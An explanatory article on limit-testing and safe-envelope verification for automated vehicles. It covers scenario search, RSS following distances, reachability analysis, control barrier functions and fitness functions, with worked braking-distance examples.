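# Limit-testing and safe-envelope verification of autonomous systems

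## What limit-testing is and which limits it tests

Limit-testing checks autonomous vehicles and robots by putting them, usually in simulation, into situations where a correct system comes close to the edge of safe behaviour and a faulty one goes over it. In safe-envelope verification, engineers define that edge as a set of measurable limits, called the safe envelope, and gather evidence that the machine stays within them. Much of the work concerns road vehicles.

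### One car closing on another

An automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when another car, moving at a constant 20 metres per second, enters its lane some distance ahead. The automated car gets closer, brakes, and then follows it at the same speed.

The automated car is the system under test. The type of situation, with its parameters left open, is the scenario. This one has three parameters: the two speeds, and the gap between the cars at the moment when the slower one arrives. Fixing all three gives a single test case, and the set of all test cases that the parameters allow is the scenario space. (Usage varies. Some authors keep "scenario" for the single case and call the type a "logical" or "parameterised" scenario.)

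Scenarios used in practice have more parameters. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a highway scenario with three other cars. Each has a starting position between 0 and 300 metres, a starting time between 0 and 3 seconds and a target speed between 80 and 140 km/h, and one of them changes lanes at a time between 6 and 13 seconds. Testing only ten values for each of these ten parameters would require ten billion test cases. Most of these are useless, for instance because the automated car never changes lanes or because another car manoeuvres several seconds too late to matter.

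So testers search the space for useful cases instead of covering all of it. A program starts with a few test cases, which may be old, written by experts or random. A simulator runs the system under test through each one. A score measures how useful each run was, and a separate rule, called the oracle, decides whether the run passed or failed. Designing the score is a problem in its own right. An optimiser then changes the parameters to try to improve the score, and the loop repeats until the computing budget runs out or the scores stop improving. The simulation has to be live because the car's reactions change what happens next, so nobody can predict from the parameters alone where the cars will be ten seconds later.

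### What makes a test case good

Hauer and colleagues call a test case "good" if it can expose a fault, meaning that a correct system reaches the limits of the safe envelope but a faulty system exceeds them.

Suppose the envelope requires an automated car to always keep a gap of at least the distance it covers in one second. At 30 metres per second, it needs 30 metres. The margin is the actual gap minus the required gap, so a negative margin means the car has left the envelope. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while a faulty version takes a full second to react.

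If the slower car arrives 100 metres ahead, as in typical driving, both versions pass with more than 50 metres to spare. If it arrives 5 metres ahead, both versions hit it, as would any car with ordinary brakes. Neither test distinguishes the two versions. The only good test case of the three is 40 metres, where the sound version passes with half a metre to spare and the faulty one fails by four and a half metres.

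Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two errors in testing, false acceptance and false rejection. False acceptance is a pass that means little because the test was too easy. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any adjustment, so the result is the same whether the car was driving properly or recklessly. False rejection is a failure in a test that the vehicle could not have passed. This happens often. In a manual analysis that Li and colleagues cite, other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes produced by AV-Fuzzer, a program that generates difficult traffic.

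The definition is hard to apply in practice because it compares a correct system with a faulty one, and a tester has just one system, of unknown quality. The tester can instead search for the worst case, the test case in which that system's margin is smallest. Hauer and colleagues treat a system as safe if its margin stays at or above zero even there. That inference holds only if the search found the worst case, which a heuristic search does not guarantee. It also requires sensible bounds on the scenario space. In the closing-car example, the smallest gap always gives the smallest margin, so a search with no lower bound on the gap would return the uninformative crash at 5 metres.

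### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The word "limit" covers three different lines here, and all of them appear in the closing-car example.

The edge of the envelope is a limit on behaviour. It is the required distance, which falls from 30 metres at the start of the run to 20 at the end as the car slows down. The limit is the same for any car in that position, however well it performs. A car that crosses it fails under the rule, even if it doesn't collide with anything.

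The performance boundary lies in scenario space. It is a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the system's performance, and in the simplest case the change is from pass to fail. For the car above it runs through a starting gap of 39.5 metres. During the half-second of reaction time the car closes by 5 metres. Then it brakes, and the gap and the required distance shrink together. The tightest moment comes a second and a half into the braking, when the car is doing 24 metres per second and is exactly 24 metres behind. With a starting gap of 39 metres it would fail, with 40 it passes, and both are boundary cases. In general, for a car at speed v closing at a relative speed u, with reaction time r, braking rate b and a required time gap T, the smallest starting gap that it can handle is

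g = vT + ur + (u − bT)² / 2b

as long as u is at least bT. (The formula assumes that the slower car holds its speed and that nobody swerves.) If the slower car does 15 metres per second instead of 20, the boundary moves out to about 52.6 metres; if it does 25, the boundary comes in to about 32.6. These points trace a line across the scenario space. The line belongs to one car, since r and b are properties of that car.

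The avoidability limit also lies in scenario space, but physics sets it. Suppose that the brakes and tyres can deliver 8 metres per second squared. A perfect driver with no reaction time at all could then keep this car inside the envelope from a starting gap of 30.25 metres, and no driver could do it from less. The position of the line depends on what counts as failure:

| Failure means | The car under test fails below | Every car with these brakes fails below |
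|---|---|---|
| Leaving the envelope | 39.5 m | 30.25 m |
| Touching the slower car | 17.5 m | 6.25 m |

The interesting test cases lie between the two columns. With a starting gap of 35 metres, the car under test leaves the envelope by 4.5 metres. This is a real fault, even though the cars never come closer than 17.5 metres, because a better driver with the same brakes would have stayed inside the envelope. With a starting gap of 25 metres, the car is outside the envelope from the start, and whoever pulled in front of it caused the breach.

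That the performance boundary belongs to one system has consequences for how companies test. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, took three versions of one lane-changing system and searched for the worst case of each, using 400 simulated runs per search. In every run the car had to change lanes behind another car. System A planned to stay half a second behind other traffic. System B was the same with 1.2 seconds. System C was B with a gentler speed controller, the sort of change an engineer might make for the passengers' comfort. They then ran each system through the other systems' worst cases. The entries are the smallest margins, in metres:

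| Test case | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Worst case found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst case found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

System A has a serious fault, a shortfall of 14 metres, but it passes both of the tests that the search found for systems B and C, so a company that re-used either test on A would have missed the fault. The experiment covers one type of scenario and one family of systems, and it leaves out the sensors, but it is enough to show that re-used tests can miss a serious fault. Hauer and colleagues do not claim that re-use always fails. The old tests keep their value if the engineers have good reason to believe that an update did not change the driving behaviour. Otherwise, the quality of those tests for the new version is unknown.

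### Why distance driven is not a substitute

The obvious alternative to limit-testing is to drive a long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death, because a fleet with exactly that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, and a fleet with the American rate would have that many in about 8.8 billion miles (14 billion kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to drive that far.

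These figures date from when Google's whole test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is ample data on common events. Waymo counts 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. An independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles also found fewer crashes overall, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

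At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving over 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths, too few for a comparison to establish much, so Waymo publishes no separate result for fatalities. Its comparison also covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles, so it doesn't cover the closing-car example. The cities have no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

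A more basic difficulty for a tester is that the 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, because splitting them up would reduce statistical power, and the next release has no miles of its own. The three-system experiment shows how much a small adjustment can change. The mileage also comes too late to inform the decision to release. Waymo treats the crash record as a check after deployment and approves each release by other means. Road driving does provide a rate, which limit-testing cannot. A test case at 39 metres shows that the car fails at that gap, but not how often such a gap occurs in traffic.

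Replaying recorded drives in a simulator does not avoid the problem. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that this generally amounts to random testing, because a recorded situation may be a good test for one system and irrelevant for another.

### When the safe region itself is unclear

So far the example has had a known envelope, known brakes and a complete list of parameters. Real projects often lack one of these, and the remedy depends on which one is missing.

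Sometimes there is no agreed threshold. The one-second rule above was a choice, and a cautious regulator could ask for two seconds. The performance boundary would then move from 39.5 to 65.5 metres, and an unchanged car would fail test cases that it used to pass. More simulation cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on what people should count as safe. For a delivery robot passing a pedestrian on a pavement, there may be no settled answer to start from.

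In other projects, people agree on the threshold but don't know the safe set, which is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system safe from then on. If the rule is "no contact" and the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, a car closing at 10 metres per second is in the safe set if it has at least 6.25 metres left. It needs 12.5 metres on a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, and 50 metres on ice that limits it to 1. A tester who doesn't know the grip can't tell in which states a collision is already unavoidable, even though the definition of failure is clear. When nobody can write down a machine's dynamics accurately, testers have to estimate the safe set from data.

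The remaining difficulty is conditions that nobody listed. Engineers draw their scenarios from requirements, safety analyses, traffic rules and recorded drives. They use much the same material to describe the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather and speeds they designed the system for. Hauer and colleagues assume that an expert supplies the scenario and its parameters, and leave open how to derive them. Suppose the slower car carries a ladder that sticks out two metres behind it, and the automated car's sensors measure the distance to the bumper. The scenario's only parameters are the two speeds and the gap, so no test case includes the ladder. The automated car can pass every test case with its margin intact and still be two metres closer to a collision than the results show.

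## Writing down the safe envelope

The closing-car example used a one-second rule to keep the arithmetic easy. A real project needs a rule that someone can defend. The obvious rule, "do not crash", is little use by itself because any vehicle will break it if a slow car cuts in close enough, as Chou, Sahin and colleagues point out in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018).

A safe envelope can be specified by limiting the conditions in which the system drives, prescribing a distance calculated from speeds and braking ability, or computing the set of safe states from a model of the vehicle. Every road vehicle needs a statement of conditions and at least one of the other two.

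### Limiting the conditions

That statement of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). The international standard for writing one is ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, first edition, August 2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (anything fixed in place, such as road types, junctions and lane markings), environment (weather, dust, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

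An ODD that includes an item also includes everything beneath it, even conditions the writer didn't consider. An entry for "rainfall" includes cloudbursts, so if a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the manufacturer has to specify that in the ODD. Entries can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

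The standard calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where, for instance, the system should not switch on. It does not specify procedures for those tests or set requirements for monitoring conditions on the road. A vehicle must monitor those conditions to detect that it has left its ODD.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that earlier definitions of the ODD rested on ambiguous terms and caused many misunderstandings. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where the vehicle will actually work, but is inconsistent about which is larger. One paragraph describes the target domain as often the larger, and a later one in the same clause describes the ODD as generally the larger. The difference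 between the two domains matters because the vehicle will meet conditions that are in the target domain but outside the ODD, and it was not designed for them. ASAM (2025), an association that publishes standards for automotive simulation and testing, has released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. Even so, a Volkswagen engineer who works with it told an ASAM seminar in March 2026 that the industry is not always clear on what "ODD", "service area" and "scenario" mean, according to Iggulden (2026), in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*.

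Even a perfectly clear ODD would not specify how the system should behave. A car travelling 5 metres behind another at 108 km/h, on a dry motorway in daylight, may be well inside its ODD. ISO defines the ODD as the conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely, but testing has to establish whether it does.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules apply to systems with a defined operational design domain (ODD) and require them to be at least as safe within it as a "competent and careful human driver". They don't prescribe fixed performance metrics, so a manufacturer that wants to test against a required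 distance has to look outside the rules for one.

### A distance derived from the laws of motion

The best-known way to write down the safe envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is an attempt to express the legal duty of care mathematically. A driver has to guard against reasonable mistakes by others but can't prevent every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

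RSS formalises five rules of thumb, among them not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The simplest is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose one car is following another in the same lane and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. It then brakes at no less than a promised minimum rate until it stops. The distance between the cars when the front one starts braking is safe if they don't touch.

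Write v for the speed of the rear car and w for that of the front car, r for the response time, a for the greatest acceleration during it, b for the rear car's minimum braking and B for the front car's maximum braking. The smallest safe distance is

d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero, if the result is negative. With both cars at 30 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 and front-car braking of 8 metres per second squared, the terms come to the following, in metres:

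| Term | What it measures | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| vr | Travel during the response time at steady speed | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| ½ar² | Extra travel because the rear car may be accelerating | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (v + ar)² / 2b | Braking distance from the speed it has now reached, 31 m/s | 120.1 | 160.2 |
| − w² / 2B | Distance the front car covers before it stops | −56.3 | −56.3 |
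| d | Smallest safe distance | 79.1 | 119.2 |

The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either at the start or at the end.

Requiring a safe distance isn't enough, because another driver can take that distance away. RSS therefore adds a duty, the "proper response", which applies when the distance becomes unsafe. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a. After that it must brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions goes through the journey step by step. It shows that no collision can happen while the distance is safe, and that each time the distance becomes unsafe, the response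 makes it safe again or stops the car without contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the case of cars in one lane with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and reports that the model is free of collisions.

The choice of envelope can change the result of a test. In the earlier closing-car example, with the slower car arriving 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, RSS requires a gap of 110.4 metres. The situation is therefore dangerous from the start, through no fault of the automated car, and the test checks how the car responds. The faulty version fails because it starts to brake half a second too late. The sound version passes under the one-second rule but fails under RSS. It starts braking on time but stops when it has matched the other car's speed, at a gap of 22.5 metres. RSS requires 40.4 metres at that speed, so the car should have kept braking.

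RSS has the advantage that its calculation is open to anyone and needs few inputs. A car can also deal with each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues presented RSS partly as an alternative to scenario tests, which they distrust because developers can tune a car to pass them. But testers still need to check whether a real system keeps to the rule, and Hauer and colleagues name RSS as one of the models that can supply the safe distance for that check.

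### The trouble with the brakes

The rear car's braking affects the distance most in this example. Doubling the response time to one second raises the distance from 79 to 103 metres, and assuming the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 raises it to 90. Reducing the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 adds 40 metres.

That is a problem because a car has no exact measure of how hard it can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, confirm the formula for common situations and then describe what can affect its inputs. (Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three.) Friction limits how hard a car can brake, and gravity reduces its braking on a downhill slope. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.41, a car can brake at 4.0 metres per second squared on the level but only at 3.0 down a slope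 of one in ten. The slope alone accounts for the difference between the two columns of the table. Cornering and worn tyres also reduce the grip available for braking, and hot or wet brakes reduce the force further.

The front car, by contrast, may brake harder than expected, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or softer tyres. Even an accurate measurement of average friction doesn't remove the uncertainty, because braking depends on the strip of road under each tyre. For example, the front car may brake in a cleared track through the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

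The cautious solution is to assume the worst of everything. Koopman and colleagues calculated what that costs for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), again with a response time of half a second. These are some of their distances, in metres, with braking given as a fraction of gravity (1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared):

| Front car brakes at | Own braking at least 0.05 g (ice) | Own braking at least 0.3 g | Own braking at least 0.6 g |
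|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.7 g | 681.7 | 86.4 | 26.9 |
| up to 1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| any rate | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

No one would accept a car that keeps 700 metres back on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues call this restriction a loss of permissiveness, the freedom to operate without breaking the safety rule. Sometimes no following distance is enough. In one of their examples, a car hits ice halfway down a steep valley road and slides to the bottom. The car ahead, which has slid up the far side, then slides back down into it.

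They also found a case that the formula misses. Its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4, with starting speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second and the other values as before. Comparing the stopping points gives a safe distance of 25.3 metres. But the rear car needs 26.9 metres, because it closes fast enough to hit the front car while both are still moving. If it starts 26 metres behind, the cars collide, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues supply an extra formula for this case. A tester who takes the distance from RSS should check that the version in use includes it.

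Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated the problem of not knowing how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a very high value makes the model safer but the driving too cautious to be useful, so they want regulation to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads if necessary. This would settle who is to blame when a front car brakes harder than the agreed figure, but it would not prevent the collision, and a car would still have to detect the road condition.

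The industry has partly agreed on what to assume about other people's behaviour. The engineering association IEEE's standard 2846 sets out a minimum set of assumptions that a safety model must consider about what other road users may reasonably do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses, for example, whether a model should allow for road users who might suddenly jump sideways into the road, or only for what experience makes foreseeable. IEEE published the standard in April 2022 and later added a guide, IEEE 3321, on how to determine values or ranges for the assumptions. It also lists an amendment awaiting publication.

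IEEE 2846 answers only part of the objection. It addresses B, the braking of the car in front, but not b, which depends on the vehicle's own condition and on the road. It also leaves out perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

To cover varied road conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, or "micro-ODDs", each with narrow bounds on the values that affect the safe distance. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep hill with ice. Engineers then prove the safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The car can estimate conditions from maps, weather reports and temperature, so near freezing it can switch to the icy region before it reaches a bridge.

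Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty around. They answer that all of it now lies in whether the car has chosen the right region, and they leave the mathematics of that choice to future work. The division into regions still helps testing, because each region has a calculated worst case that a tester can try on a track or in a simulator. It also helps identify the most important tests, those where the car picks the wrong region. In the middle row of the table above, a car that estimates it can brake at 0.6 g keeps a distance of 40.5 metres, but it needs 100.1 metres if the road allows only 0.3 g.

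### Computing the safe set from a model

RSS fixes the rear car's response in advance and requires enough room to carry it out. The alternative is to find the states from which at least one response would keep the car safe. A state is the list of numbers that describe the situation at one moment, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them.

Those states form the safe set. It is smaller than the set of states that the rule allows, since a car may be touching nothing and already be unable to stop in time. (Chou and colleagues call the first the "maximal controlled invariant set" and use "safe set" for the second, so it pays to check which one an author means.)

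Reachability analysis studies which states a system can reach from which others. For safety, engineers usually work backwards from the forbidden states, finding every state from which the system can end up in one whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. The calculation treats driving as a game in which the controller chooses the braking and steering, and an imaginary opponent chooses everything else, such as the acceleration of the car in front, within stated bounds. A state is in the safe set if the controller, starting there, can avoid the forbidden states against every move the opponent is allowed.

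Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead of a plain yes or no:

V(x) = max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>d</sub> min<sub>t ≥ 0</sub> m(x(t))

Here x is the present state, x(t) is the state after time t, m is the margin, u is the controller's choices and d is the opponent's. V is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if the controller does as well as possible and everything else goes as badly as the bounds permit. The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more. In the full theory, both sides react as the game goes on, and the order of their moves matters. The name comes from the partial differential equation that V satisfies, which a computer solves backwards in time.

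In the closing-car example, V is simple enough to work out by hand. If the rule is "no contact", the brakes give 8 metres per second squared and the car ahead holds its speed, V is the gap minus 6.25 metres. If the opponent can also brake the front car at up to 8, the rear car, travelling at 30 metres per second, needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car, at 20, needs 25, so V is the gap minus 31.25 metres. With the same brakes and speeds, the required gap is five times as large because the assumption about the other driver has changed. The RSS formula gives the same 31.25 metres if the response time is zero and both cars brake at 8. RSS is in effect a small reachability problem solved on paper, with a slower response and weaker brakes built in.

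Most vehicles are too complicated for that, so the computer covers the state space with a grid and calculates V at every point. With 100 grid points for each variable, every added variable multiplies the work by 100, so a faster computer hardly helps. Three variables need a million points, and a single copy of V takes up 8 megabytes at eight bytes per point. Six variables need a trillion points and 8 terabytes. Four cars on a motorway, each with two coordinates and a speed, have twelve variables and would need 10²⁴ points.

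For simpler models, some methods need less computation. Chou and colleagues use linear models, so they can represent the sets as polyhedra (solid shapes with flat faces) instead of using a grid. Their car-following model has three state variables and their lane-keeping model has four. The approximations can be conservative, which may leave a band of states that the calculation can't show to be either safe or beyond recovery.

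The result also depends on the bounds set for the opponent. In the car-following model, the car in front never brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared, about an eighth of the figure in the RSS example. That bound may be reasonable for studying a cruise controller in flowing traffic, but the safe set computed from it doesn't guarantee safety if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

### Control barrier functions

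A control barrier function avoids the grid. An engineer proposes a function h of the state that is positive inside some region, zero on its edge and negative outside, and then checks it. It qualifies if, at every state in the region, the controller has at least one action available for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.) The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the region and always obeys the condition therefore stays there.

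Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle in a straight line, at speed v and distance s, with brakes that can deliver 8 metres per second squared. The natural first guess is h = s, the distance itself. It doesn't work. The distance shrinks at the rate v whatever the brakes do at that instant, so a car that arrives at the edge with any speed left has no action that satisfies the condition. The function has to include the stopping distance:

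h = s − v² / 16

If the car brakes at a rate c, then h changes at the rate −v + vc/8, and the condition becomes

c ≥ 8(1 − γh/v)

At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 25 metres. With γ set to 0.5 per second, a car that is 65 metres from the obstacle has h = 40 and doesn't have to brake yet. At 45 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so h qualifies. A larger γ lets the car start braking later but doesn't change the protected region.

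Because the check concerns only the present moment, it is quick enough to run while the vehicle drives. Engineers can use it as a supervisor that overrides the main controller only when that controller chooses an action that breaks the condition. Chou and colleagues do the same with their computed sets. RSS can also work this way. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a switch that gives control to a simple controller when the vehicle no longer has the RSS distance, and returns control to the main one once that distance is safely restored.

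The hard part is finding h. For a car on a straight road, this takes only school physics, but no general method exists for a machine with many moving parts, and a function that is easy to verify may cover only a small part of the safe set. A wrong model also causes the same problem as in RSS. If the road permits braking of only 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 50 metres to stop, but the function doesn't require full braking until the car has only 25 metres left.

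### How a badly drawn envelope shows itself

These methods differ in what somebody has to know beforehand and in what they can promise in return:

| Specification | What somebody must know | What it guarantees if that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The conditions the system was designed for, and those it is in now | Nothing about behaviour |
| RSS distance and response | Both speeds, the gap, the response time, and limits on acceleration and braking | A car that keeps to the rule does not hit the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed |
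| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, and bounds on everything the controller does not control | From every state in the set some controller can stay safe, though the system under test may not be that controller |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid function h | Any controller that obeys the condition stays in the region, which may be smaller than the safe set |

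For all but the first, the guarantee holds only under its assumptions. In every case, testing gives some indication of whether the envelope itself is right.

An envelope that is too wide permits unsafe states, so a car can crash even after doing everything it could. Suppose a tester uses the RSS distance of 79 metres, which assumes the automated car can brake at 4 m/s², on a road that allows only 3 m/s². A run begins with a gap of 90 metres, which is inside the envelope. The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The automated car responds on time, brakes as hard as the road permits and hits the stationary front car at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). The crash resulted from the incorrect safe distance, not from a mistake by the driving software.

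If the envelope is too narrow, the tester will see many failures that involve no danger. A common rule of thumb for drivers is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at 30 metres per second is 60 metres. That is 19 metres less than the RSS figures above require, so a driver following the rule would constantly be in breach in ordinary traffic. Yet if the brakes can really deliver 8 metres per second squared instead of the promised 4, the car needs only 19 metres to stop safely. A search for failures will return many such runs, making the few that matter hard to pick out. One check is to continue the simulation after the breach and make the front car brake as hard as the model allows. If the cars never come close to touching, the envelope is probably stricter than it needs to be. That may still be a deliberate choice, since the promised braking has to hold in poor conditions too.

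The check works only if the simulator doesn't share the envelope's assumptions. A simulator that gives every road enough grip to brake at 4 metres per second squared will never produce the crash at 13 metres per second, however many times it is run. Test scenarios therefore have to vary friction, slope and brake condition over ranges measured on real roads and vehicles, rather than ranges taken from the formula.

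## Turning the envelope into a score

A safe envelope is enough to decide whether a run passed, but not to guide a search. In the closing-car example with the one-second rule, runs with starting gaps of 100, 80 and 60 metres all pass. The score provides a basis for trying 40 metres next rather than 120, which three identical passes do not.

If the score stays the same over a large part of the scenario space, the optimiser has no information there about where to search next. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of general software rather than vehicles, found that these flat areas are common and make the search harder, although searching with a score still beat searching without one on most of the programs. Scores can also fail because one component outweighs the rest, or because the best score goes to a test that would never happen in traffic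 or to a run in which the event under test never took place.

### The smallest margin

Hauer and colleagues use the smallest margin in the whole run as the score. With d(t) for the actual distance to the car ahead at time t and s(t) for the required distance, it is

f = min<sub>t</sub> (d(t) − s(t))

The optimiser tries to minimise the score, f. In the closing-car example, f is the starting gap minus 39.5 metres. Shortening the gap by a metre therefore lowers the score by a metre, and the search can follow that slope to the performance boundary.

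It would be simpler to use the smallest distance between the cars, but that misleads the search because the required distance grows with speed. Suppose one car follows another at the same speed, and the envelope is the RSS distance with the values used earlier and own braking of 4 metres per second squared:

| Speed of both cars | Gap | Required distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 10.4 m | +1.6 m |
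| 30 m/s | 60 m | 79.1 m | −19.1 m |

A search for the smallest distance would choose the first run, where the car is inside its envelope, over the second, where it is 19 metres outside.

The margin also serves as the test oracle, since any negative margin is a failure. Hauer and colleagues suggest comparing systems by the margin each has in its own worst case.

A margin in metres still biases the search towards fast traffic. At 8 metres per second, a gap of 5 metres is less than half of what RSS requires, yet the margin is only −5.4 metres. The car in the second row of the table has three quarters of its required distance, but its margin is far lower. Dividing the gap by the required distance would reverse the order. Neither ranking is inherently correct, but a tester who wants to find faults at town speeds should either use this ratio or search each speed range separately.

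### Making sure the manoeuvre happens

A margin alone is not enough to score the ten-parameter motorway scenario of Hauer and colleagues. The automated car pulls away from standstill and catches up with a slow car in its lane. It then moves into the middle lane behind a second car, the lead car, while a third, the merging car, moves into the same lane behind it. The test is whether the automated car keeps a safe distance from the lead car during this double lane change.

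If the score were only the margin to the lead car, calculated from the cars' positions along the road, the search would rate some safe runs as excellent tests. For example, if the automated car never changes lanes and drives alongside the lead car at 30 metres per second, the distance is zero and the margin is −79 metres, although the cars are in different lanes and nothing dangerous has happened.

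Narrowing the parameter ranges can't reliably prevent this, because the automated car itself decides when and where to change lanes. Hauer and colleagues therefore put the conditions into the score, using templates for position and timing. A template gives zero if the condition holds and otherwise measures how far the run was from meeting it. For a car that should be in a gap between two others, for example, the measure is its distance from the middle of the gap. (Anyone copying the templates should take the rule for "behind one other car" from the worked example, since the general version is printed with its condition reversed.)

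For the double lane change, the score goes through these conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails:

1. The automated car changes lanes. If it does not, the score is infinite.
2. The automated car is behind the lead car when it crosses the lane marking. If not, the measure is how far ahead it is.
3. The merging car is behind the automated car when it crosses its own lane marking. If not, the measure is again how far ahead it is.
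4. The two lane changes coincide. The merging car may start up to one second before the automated car and must finish no later. If it doesn't, the measure is the time between the midpoints of the two manoeuvres, after moving the start of the automated car's manoeuvre one second earlier to match the allowance.

Only a run that meets all four gets a margin, which is the smallest value of actual minus required distance during the automated car's lane change.

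These measures are in different units and overlap in size, so Hauer and colleagues add an offset to each failed condition. They use powers of ten, starting at 1,000 for the timing condition and 10,000 for the one before it. Continuing that pattern, some invented runs would score as follows:

| What happened in the run | Score |
|---|---|
| The automated car stayed in its lane | infinite |
| It changed lanes 40 m ahead of the lead car | 100,040 |
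| It changed behind the lead car, but the merging car was 25 m ahead of it | 10,025 |
| The positions were right, but the midpoints were 3 s apart | 1,003 |
| All conditions held, with a smallest margin of 12 m | 12 |
| All conditions held, with a smallest margin of −4 m | −4 |

Without the offsets, the badly timed run would score 3 and beat the valid run, which scores 12. Each offset must exceed the highest score that the next condition down can produce. If it does, the search first finds runs of the right form and then looks for the most dangerous among them.

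This score also has weaknesses. Its first level gives every run without a lane change the same score. Hauer and colleagues accept this because many test cases in this scenario space contain a lane change, so random trials soon find one. For a rarer manoeuvre, the first level would need a measure that distinguishes between runs without it. The margin also covers only the lane change, so a breach one second after the automated car has settled into its new lane does not count.

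The strict order can also waste information. A run that gets the merging car exactly right but puts the automated car just ahead of the lead car earns no credit for the merging car. The multi-objective version avoids this by keeping the five numbers in a list. The two position conditions and the timing condition all require the automated car to change lanes, but they don't depend on each other, so the search can improve them at the same time. The margin stays at infinity until the other four numbers are zero.

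One list beats another if no entry is worse and at least one is better. Suppose one run fails only the second condition, by 40 metres, and another fails only the third, by 25. The single score ranks the second run far ahead, 10,025 against 100,040. Neither run's list beats the other's, so a search that compares lists can keep both runs as starting points.

Hauer and colleagues wrote scores of this kind for 24 types of motorway scenario drawn from recordings of crashes and near-crashes, the most complex of which is the double lane change. This shows that the templates can express a wide range of motorway situations. The researchers provide videos of the worst cases that the two versions found, but they do not measure how much the templates speed up a search. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner (2021) extended the approach to intersections in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous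 Driving Systems*.
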